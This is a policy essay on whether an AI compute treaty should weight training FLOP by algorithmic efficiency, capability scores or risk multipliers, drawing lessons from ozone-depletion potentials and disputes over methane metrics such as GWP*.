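The export quotas of 2025 treated all TPP alike, and most draft treaties treat all FLOP alike, however good a developer's training methods are. An AI counterpart to ozone-depletion potential (ODP) would correct for this. It would multiply the physical compute of each training run by a factor, so that officials could compare runs that used different methods, or add them together:

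weighted compute = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

Here C is a run's FLOP and w is its weight relative to a reference method, which has a weight of 1, as CFC-11 does in the ozone treaty. The weight could reflect how efficiently the developer's algorithms use compute, how well the finished model does on tests, or how much risk it poses.

A weight is useful only if it differs between runs in the same year. Suppose they all have a weight of 5 and the treaty limits each run to 10²⁵ weighted FLOP. Each run may then use up to 2 × 10²⁴ physical FLOP, a limit the drafters could have written into the treaty directly. Most of the difficulty in designing a weight lies in distinguishing between such runs.

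### Effective compute

AI forecasters already use one weighted measure, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by the researcher Anson Ho, defines it as:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a capability that the reference method reaches with 3 × 10²⁴, the efficiency gain is threefold and the run counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, although Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

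Two OpenAI models show why a drafter might want such a weight. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, so a treaty that counted FLOP would treat them as equal. But gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Ho's article puts the implied efficiency gain at two- to fivefold a year. Over five years that compounds to between 32-fold and 3,125-fold, so the weight is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred even for two models with equal compute.

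### How researchers estimate efficiency

As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually measure the rise in capability over some period, subtract the part due to growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way. The share attributed to algorithms therefore also includes anything else that raises test scores, such as training on questions that resemble the test.

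Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as increasing N by one fixed percentage and D by another. They fitted these percentages to data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which later writers usually round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training.

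Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a capability score calculated from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They related the score to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the annual efficiency gain is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The answer varies widely with the family that supplies k:

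| Family | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra compute explains little of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms. Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect, so the full range is wide, from 1- to 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

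MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, gives the highest of the well-known estimates. Scher took several capability levels and measured how fast the minimum training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a mean weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level's importance was about 60-fold.

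*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates algorithmic progress at individual capability levels at between about 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the overall result. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. Scher forecasts about 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

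### Why the estimates differ

These studies measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The two studies by Ho and his co-authors come closer to measuring how much improved methods help at the frontier. Scher's study and Ho's 2025 study include some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study excludes.

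A later developer can catch up faster by training on the output of the first model to reach a capability. Ho's article for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. Counting only its own compute, DistilBERT is about 33 times as efficient as BERT. But it depended on BERT, and the two together took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. If a treaty counted the larger model's compute, as Aguirre would, and also gave the small model a weight of 33, it would count the same advantage twice. Ho and his co-authors left distilled models out of the 2025 study.

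An older study by Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result of this method also depends on the target score. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress.

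Several estimates are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that efficiency on fixed tasks improves roughly threefold a year, whether measured in training or in inference. But agreement is weaker evidence if the estimates share an error. Ho accepts a criticism that the 2024 study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which could make its growth rate as much as nine times too high. He still guesses that progress is now about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

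*The Closing Window* (2026) cites the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP and methods two years newer than the reference:

| Assumed gain per year | Weight after two years | Weighted compute of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-fold | 256 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60-fold | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ weighted FLOP, this run is legal at the lowest rate and 360 times over the limit at the highest. The ozone treaty's widest ranges are much narrower. For HCFC-235, the highest value is about 17 times the lowest. If an AI treaty used the highest value, as the ozone treaty does, it would ban almost all training with recent methods.

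### The weight changes with the size of the run

A kilogram of CFC-113 has the same ODP whether a factory makes one tonne or a thousand. The efficiency gain from a new training method, however, may depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number. A new method with compute C ÷ f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

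They trained small transformers, the design on which today's language models are based, and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an earlier design. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. From results like these, the researchers estimate that all the innovations of 2012 to 2023 together gave a gain of under 100 for small runs and about 3,360 at the scale of notable models in 2023. The second figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

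If the gain grows with scale, a FLOP in a large run counts for more than a FLOP in a small one, whereas every tonne of a given chemical counts the same. Ho's article reports gains of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP from the same experiments. With those gains, thirty transformer runs of the smaller size would use as much physical compute as one run of the larger size, but have only about a quarter of its weighted compute. This might be reasonable if danger rises steeply with the size of a run, but officials could not calculate a country's weighted total from its physical total.

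The choice of reference method also matters. If the ozone negotiators had chosen CFC-113 as the reference gas, they would have divided every weight by 0.8, but each percentage cut would have required the same reductions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A government with old methods and one with new methods would therefore each have a reason to prefer a particular reference.

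Officials also could not publish a weight for each technique and multiply the weights. When the researchers multiplied the gains from individual innovations, they got 21.7, but a model that combined the innovations had a gain of only 7.9.

Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements shared across the field from those specific to particular developers. Shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the study period. Developer-specific methods changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, and efficiency also varied between models from the same developer. The study leaves out reasoning models and uses few benchmarks, but it suggests that a weight based only on the year would miss most of the difference between runs. To assign a weight to each developer,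 inspectors would need to examine the code and data that developers guard most closely.

### Capability indices

Officials could avoid studying the methods if they measured the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

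expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, without using the models' compute or release dates. Equally difficult benchmarks can differ in α. A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

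The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless by themselves. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so subtracting 120 from every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. It does change any total:

| Country | Models | Total on the published scale | Total after subtracting 120 |
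|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two at 130 | 260 | 20 |
| B | One at 150 | 150 | 30 |

Country A has the larger total on one scale and Country B on the other, though the models are the same. The effect of a percentage cut also depends on the scale. Halving GPT-5's score gives 75 on the published scale, but on the shifted scale it gives 15, which corresponds to a published score of 135. The index has an arbitrary zero, as degrees Celsius do, so adding scores doesn't give a meaningful total. A treaty could still use the index to cap each model's score, since that requires no addition.

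Even the intervals between scores depend on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

Drafters could convert the index back into an additive quantity by estimating how much compute the reference method would need to reach the same score. This quantity is effective compute, and the conversion greatly magnifies errors in k. On the capability scale in the study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ratio of their reference-equivalent compute is e^(0.56 ÷ k), which is 16 if k is 0.20 and 106 if k is 0.12. GPT-5 probably used less physical training compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two models by FLOP alone would reverse their order.

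### Two runs of equal size

The choice of benchmark can reverse which of two training runs has the greater weight. Suppose developers X and Y each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, X using more code and Y more images. On both a coding test and an image test, a reference model scores 40 per cent with 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The weight of a run is then 10^((score − 40) ÷ 20).

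| Basis for the weight | X's score | Y's score | X's weighted FLOP | Y's weighted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | 60% | 50% | 10 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Image test | 46% | 54% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Average of the two tests | 53% | 52% | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Average after splitting the image test in two | 50.7% | 52.7% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes that each model gets the same score on both halves of the image test. Under the simple average, X exceeds a treaty ceiling of 4.2 × 10²⁴ weighted FLOP and Y does not. Splitting the image questions into two tests reverses this result, although both models give the same answers as before.

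Real models differ in similar ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its influence on their results. In a treaty, each government would have a reason to favour benchmarks on which its own companies' models scored poorly. The ozone negotiators had less to argue about, because an ODP measures a single kind of damage.

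### Risk weights

A weight could also try to measure danger directly. In 2026, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed "risk-weighted" permits for compute. Joel Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance. Under his plan, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute for them. Developers then need tradable permits, which the regulator could auction. Independent evaluations determine a multiplier for each developer:

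permits needed = risk multiplier × training compute

Developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse get a lower multiplier. Christoph does not suggest values for it. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the multiplier were 0.5, and for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it were 2. A developer could therefore reduce the number of permits it needs by spending money on safety.

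With risk multipliers, a cap on permits would no longer fix total physical compute. A cap of 10²⁷ permits would allow 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every developer had a multiplier of 2, and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every developer had a multiplier of 0.5. If the multipliers were accurate, total risk would be the same in both cases, despite the fourfold difference in compute. If evaluators gave low multipliers to developers whose safeguards later failed, the cap would have allowed much more risk than its drafters intended.

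Christoph cites bank regulation as a precedent. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so they can absorb losses. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, supervisors gave loans to companies a weight of 100 per cent, most home mortgages 50 per cent, and the government bonds of most rich countries zero. Capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. A bank with $100 million of company loans and $100 million of mortgages had $150 million of risk-weighted assets, so it needed $12 million of capital.

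Both schemes multiply something countable by a judgement of risk, and Christoph says both involve the same tradeoffs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. But bank supervisors can check their weights against decades of data on which borrowers failed to repay. AI catastrophes have no such record, so evaluators would have little evidence for whether a multiplier should be 2 or 20. The bank rules also became easier to influence as they grew more detailed. From 2004 the Basel rules let large banks estimate risks with their own models, and in 2017 supervisors limited how far those models could reduce the risk-weighted total.

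The comparison with ODP is weaker because Christoph's multiplier depends on who trains the model, whereas CFC-11 has the same weight however careful the company using it is. He accepts that "compute is not harm" and would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications.

### Weights already in the drafts

Some laws and drafts contain weights without calling them that. When a rule sets different limits for different kinds of training, the ratio between the limits works like a weight:

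| Rule | General limit | Stricter limit | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ for post-training | 10 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model | About 3 |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 1,000 |

Only the MIRI limits are caps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a model fine-tuned above California's limit would have counted as a new covered model. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act adds together the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic data. This sum gives every stage a weight of 1, which is also a judgement about how much each contributes.

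Early reasoning methods allowed a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute, which is some evidence for giving post-training compute a higher weight. But methods and tasks vary too much for this to confirm MIRI's factor of 10.

Weights also let a developer use less compute in one stage to gain allowance for the other, but these separate limits do not. For example, under a single weighted ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with a weight of 10 on post-training, a developer that used 5 × 10²² FLOP for post-training would have room for 5 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training. The separate limits resemble the ozone treaty's baskets, in which a cut in CFCs could not offset extra halons.

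### Four demands on a weight

ODP largely meets the four demands in this table. The AI candidates meet them to different degrees:

| Measure | Known before training? | Independent of developers' secrets? | Stable over time? | Hard to influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted FLOP | Yes, from the planned run | Mostly, though inspectors need records of chip use | The unit is, but its link to capability is not | Fairly, if the counting rules are clear |
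| Effective compute, one factor for each year | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly, for any single developer |
| Effective compute, measured for each run | Only as a forecast | No | No | No |
| Capability index | No | Yes, if testers can use the model | No | No |
| Risk multiplier | Only if it rates the developer or an earlier model | No | No | No |
| Fixed weights for kinds of training | Yes | Mostly, though inspectors must know the kind | Yes, until the parties amend them | Partly, since a developer could mislabel a run |

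A developer can forecast its efficiency by training small models, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations look modest at small scale and matter only in large runs. A weight based on small trials could therefore be too low for the large runs that worry regulators most.

A model's score on the index can change even if the model doesn't, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data. It also says it may later revise the two models that fix the scale. Small shifts don't matter much to researchers who study trends, but under a treaty they could make a legal model illegal. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how the scale would adapt when models max out the present benchmarks. Highly specialised models may also score low despite being very capable in their field, so a dangerous biological model could get a small weight.

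A treaty would also reverse developers' incentives. Developers now want high scores, and Epoch AI guards against selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. If a high score reduced how much compute a developer could use, the developer would want to score badly, even on the tests Epoch AI runs.

### Whether to weight at all

The case for weighting is that physical compute doesn't reflect how efficiently developers use it, which changes quickly. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after about 25 months a fixed ceiling permits models that would have needed ten times the compute at the start. At 16-fold a year this takes 10 months, and at 60-fold it takes 7. Lowering the ceiling instead would treat efficient and inefficient developers alike, even if one needs 61 times as much compute as the other for the same result. The ozone treaty also shows that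 weights can be useful before scientists know them exactly, and drafters of climate treaties accepted weights that depend on an arbitrary choice of time period.

Supporters of unweighted compute reply that it lets inspectors and developers agree on whether a run broke the rules even when they disagree about the model's capability or danger. The main advantage of counting FLOP is that outsiders can check the result. A weight that is uncertain by a factor of 400 would undermine that advantage, because a government accused of breaking its limit could challenge the weight instead of the evidence. Drafters can deal with the clearest differences in capability or risk by setting separate limits for post-training and for biological models.

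How much an unweighted limit would miss depends partly on how researchers respond to it. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and so would weaken more slowly than past rates of progress imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past progress favoured large runs, but adds that under a long-term limit researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. In either case, weights measured before a treaty would be a poor guide, because the treaty would change which methods developers looked for.

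## Learning from disputes over greenhouse gas weights

Climate negotiators have used a weighted total for almost thirty years. They multiply the tonnes of each greenhouse gas by its global warming potential (GWP) to get a quantity in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) equivalent. The calculation resembles the one for ODP-tonnes, with CO2 as the reference gas instead of CFC-11. But scientists and governments still disagree about how to weight methane. Better measurements would settle only part of that disagreement, because the weight also depends on choices about which effects matter and when.

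### How the weight depends on the period

A gas's GWP compares the heat it traps over a chosen period with the heat that CO2 traps:

GWP of gas X over H years = heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of X ÷ heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of CO2

In symbols, this is ∫₀ᴴ F_X(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO2(t) dt. F(t) is the radiative forcing, the extra energy that the kilogram is adding to the climate t years after its release. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC (2021) gives both halves of the fraction for methane, in picowatt-years per square metre:

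| Period | 1 kg of methane | 1 kg of CO2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 28 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 8 |

Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years in the atmosphere, so it does roughly four-fifths of its warming in the first 20 years and almost none after 100. Its weight falls over longer periods mainly because CO2, the gas it is compared with, keeps trapping heat for centuries. The choice of period matters much less for a longer-lived gas such as nitrous oxide, which has a lifetime of 109 years and a GWP of 273 over both 20 and 100 years.

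Nobody had to choose a number of years in the ozone negotiations, because scientists usually calculate a gas's ozone-depletion potential over its whole life in the atmosphere.

Another measure, the global temperature potential (GTP), compares how much warmer each gas makes the planet at a single later date. Methane scores low on a 100-year GTP because most of its warming has faded by then. The IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, gives these values, which turn one million tonnes of methane into very different amounts of CO2-equivalent:

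| Measure | One million tonnes from fossil fuels | One million tonnes from other sources, such as cattle |
|---|---|---|
| GWP over 20 years | 82.5 million tonnes | 79.7 million tonnes |
| GWP over 100 years | 29.8 million tonnes | 27.0 million tonnes |
| GTP over 100 years | 7.5 million tonnes | 4.7 million tonnes |

Methane from fossil fuels has a slightly higher weight than methane from cows because it eventually turns into CO2 whose carbon had been underground. A cow's methane contains carbon that plants recently took from the air.

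Suppose a treaty sets one limit for all gases, and a gas company stops a leak of a million tonnes of methane. Its country could emit 82.5 million more tonnes of CO2 under the first measure but only 7.5 million under the last measure. Heavy users of coal and oil would prefer the first measure, at least if they had cheap ways to cut methane. A country with many cattle and few ways to reduce their emissions would prefer the last.

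### GWP*: counting the change in emissions

Steady emissions of methane and CO2 affect temperature differently. If a country's herd stays the same size for decades, the methane it adds each year roughly replaces the methane that breaks down, so the amount in the air levels off and warming grows only slowly. CO2 accumulates, so each year's emissions add to the warming. According to the IPCC, the 100-year GWP overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to 4, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

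Myles Allen, Michelle Cain and other climate scientists developed a measure called GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") to correct both errors. It gives a low weight to the emissions themselves and a high weight to how much they have changed over 20 years:

CO2-equivalent for the year = GWP-100 × [0.28 × E + 4.24 × (E − E₂₀)]

GWP-100 is the 100-year GWP, E is this year's methane emissions, and E₂₀ is the emissions 20 years earlier. The table applies the formula to livestock methane, with a GWP-100 of 27. All amounts are in millions of tonnes a year:

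| Case | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | CO2-equivalent by GWP-100 | CO2-equivalent by GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 7.6 |
| Falling by 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 24.3 | −4.6 |
| Falling by half | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | −53.5 |
| New source | 0 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 122.0 |

The GWP* figure is zero when methane emissions fall by about 6 per cent over 20 years, or 0.3 per cent a year, which is about the rate at which methane's contribution to warming stops growing. A negative figure means that the contribution is shrinking, much as it would if the country were removing CO2 from the air, but the country's methane still makes the planet warmer than it would otherwise be. The negative figure is also temporary, since it rises from −4.6 to 6.8 if emissions then stay at 0.9 million tonnes for another 20 years.

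If a country's emissions have been steady, cutting them to 1 per cent below their level of 20 years ago lowers its GWP* figure by about 16 per cent. This reflects the physics, but it also means that a modest change in farming can look like a large reduction.

### The dispute over fairness

GWP* predicts global temperature well, but the E₂₀ term in its formula causes problems when governments apply it to single countries. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, argued that this use amounts to grandfathering, which means giving larger allowances to those who polluted more in the past. A country with a large herd gets credit for small cuts because it starts from a high level, while each cow a poor country adds to its herd counts heavily against it.

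They calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 by both measures, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent:

| Country | GWP-100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GWP* assigns higher emissions to a person in Senegal than to a person in New Zealand, although New Zealand emits about ten times as much methane per person. This calculation uses an earlier version of GWP* that counts only the change in emissions, so the current formula would give somewhat different figures.

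Rogelj and Schleussner also tried other starting points, such as an equal share per person of present world emissions, or zero. Under some of these, New Zealand's figure reaches about 40 tonnes per person. They concluded that governments should use GWP* only for the world as a whole. They also warned about trade between countries that use different measures. If New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, GWP* would give the country a credit worth about two and a half years of its CO2 emissions, which it could sell to a country whose own target assumed GWP-100.

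Cain, Shine, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, replied that a measure should inform policy rather than dictate it. They argued that GWP* describes how emissions affect temperature, and that governments must still decide who should cut emissions and by how much. Governments could use it to calculate how much warming each country's methane has caused since industrialization began, and hold rich countries responsible for their share. Anyone who wants to show that New Zealand emits a lot of methane per person can publish the tonnes of methane.

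In their reply, Cain and colleagues also point out an inconsistency. If rich countries must undo the past warming from their methane, the same principle would require them to undo the past warming from their CO2 by removing it from the air, which few people demand. Cain and colleagues consider it a value judgement to treat one failure as avoidable and the other as not. They also think their critics misapplied the formula in the version that starts from zero, which produces the highest figures. Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) published a rebuttal.

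Cain and colleagues are right that GWP* does not itself set anyone's target. Their defence is less convincing for a treaty that judges compliance by the weighted figure, because the measure then determines how much each country may emit unless the parties adjust the limits to compensate. A government could accept every temperature calculation behind GWP* and still reject a limit of zero for every country, since New Zealand could meet that limit with a cut of 6 per cent over 20 years, while Senegal could not expand its herds at all.

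### Which weights governments have used

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the parent treaty of the climate agreements. Its parties adopted the 100-year GWP, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put it into practice, according to the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*. Kyoto gave methane a weight of 21. In December 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement chose 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report for reporting national emissions, and allowed countries to report by other measures as well. Cain and colleagues note that this decision covered reporting and not the setting of targets. The parties' scientific advisers tried and failed twice in 2019 to agree on a measure. Some local governments have chosen other measures, such as the 20-year GWP in New York State's climate law of 2019.

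The IPCC calculates greenhouse gas weights but recommends no particular set, because the best choice depends on the policy's purpose. In *Metrics for methane emissions*, the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, considers the 100-year global warming potential (GWP) a good choice for deciding which emissions to cut first. It warns that a country with a negative GWP* figure may still be emitting a great deal, and it wants anyone proposing another metric to make clear which countries or industries would benefit.

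The most prominent recent dispute has been in New Zealand. In October 2025 its government set a target of cutting farm methane by 14 to 24 per cent from 2017 levels by 2050, replacing an earlier range of 24 to 47 per cent. The Sakshi Post's *New Zealand sets 2050 farm methane cut at 14-24 per cent* reports that ministers based the new target on a 2024 scientific review, called the target fair to farmers and ruled out a tax on farm methane. The review estimated the cuts needed to keep methane's warming at its 2017 level, a goal known as "no additional warming".

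New Zealand's target covers only methane and is a percentage, so any weight would cancel out, as it does for carbon tetrachloride in the ozone treaty. The disagreement is over the goal. Scientists can estimate which cuts would hold methane's warming at the 2017 level, but they cannot show that New Zealand is entitled to keep causing that much warming. The country's Climate Change Commission, an official adviser, had recommended deeper cuts. In 2026 it also warned that the country was off track for a separate target of a 10 per cent cut by 2030, as the Otago Daily Times' *NZ now at risk of missing all climate targets* reports.

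Greenpeace's *NZ's controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (October 2026) publicised a study that Greenpeace had commissioned from the think tank Cerulogy. The study examined what would happen if the ten largest exporters of meat and dairy products used GWP* instead of the standard measure, GWP-100. If these countries cut livestock methane by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030, they could report −898 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2030, compared with 640 million under GWP-100. Greenpeace calls the gap of 1,538 million tonnes a bookkeeping trick that involves no "real change". But the scenario assumes a real cut of 30 per cent, which would reduce warming. Greenpeace's objection is stronger where a country uses the negative figure to justify burning more coal, under a target that its government set with GWP-100 in mind.

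Greenpeace called on New Zealand's parties to abandon the goal before the 7 November general election. The final count gave the two main blocs 65 seats each, according to Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026), so the Opportunity Party, with seven seats, may decide who forms the next government and reviews the target.

### What better science could settle

Scientific uncertainty about methane is substantial, but the choices people make about what to measure have a larger effect:

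| Reason for the difference | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the 100-year GWP of fossil methane (29.8 ± 11) | 18.8 to 40.8 | 2.2 |
| Values of the 100-year GWP in successive IPCC reports | 21 to 34 | 1.6 |
| Choice between the 100-year GTP and the 20-year GWP | 7.5 to 82.5 | 11 |
| Choice of starting point for New Zealand under GWP* | 0.9 to about 40 tonnes per person | About 40 |

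Research can narrow the first range, for instance by measuring more precisely how long methane lasts in the atmosphere. Research has also caused most of the changes in the second range, though part of that range reflects a choice of method. The value of 34 includes the extra CO2 that land and oceans release or fail to absorb as methane warms the planet. The Fifth Assessment Report also gave a lower value that excludes this CO2.

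The choice between the GTP and the GWP depends on which harms a government most wants to avoid, so better measurements would not settle it. A government that mainly fears crossing a dangerous temperature late in this century has reason to prefer the GTP, while one that cares about heatwaves in the next two decades has reason to prefer the 20-year GWP. The choice of starting point for GWP* depends on what people think countries owe each other. That choice produces the widest range, though Cain and colleagues dispute the upper end.

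Scientists must also choose which effect of emissions a weight should measure. Emissions trap heat, the heat raises temperatures, and higher temperatures cause floods, droughts and crop losses. According to the IPCC, effects later in this chain matter more to policymakers but are less certain, because each step needs another model with its own errors.

### The same choices in an AI risk weight

Weights for AI involve the same tradeoff, with effective compute near the start of the chain and Christoph's risk multiplier at the end. Designers of a risk weight would also have to make several choices that testing a model cannot settle.

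Drafters of an AI treaty would first have to decide which harm to measure. The measures for methane all describe warming, but AI risks differ in kind. A model that designs proteins might deserve a high weight for pandemic risk and almost none for cyberattacks, while the reverse might be true of a model that writes software. To combine the two risks in one number, drafters would have to decide how many crippled hospital networks are as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. They could avoid that comparison by using a separate basket for each risk, an approach for which the IPCC cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent.

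The period matters because some models stay available much longer than others. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Suppose a hosted model causes 10 units of risk a year for two years before its developer withdraws it, and a downloadable model causes 1 unit a year indefinitely:

| Period | Hosted model | Downloadable model | Weight of the hosted model relative to the downloadable one |
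|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 50 years | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |

The hosted model resembles methane, and the downloadable one resembles CO2. A treaty that counted harm over only two years would encourage developers to release models for download, even if that did more damage over fifty years. Evaluators would also have to guess how quickly defences against each model would improve, which is much harder to predict than the lifetime of a gas.

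Drafters must also choose between counting marginal effects (the risk a new model adds) and total effects (the risk from everything a country has built). Suppose Country A already has ten dangerous models and builds no more, while Country B builds its first. A marginal count gives Country A zero and Country B one, while a total count gives them ten and one. The marginal count is more useful for deciding whether to permit the next run, but it repeats the grandfathering that Rogelj and Schleussner object to. Country B could also argue that its first model hardly changes the world's risk if ten similar ones already exist.

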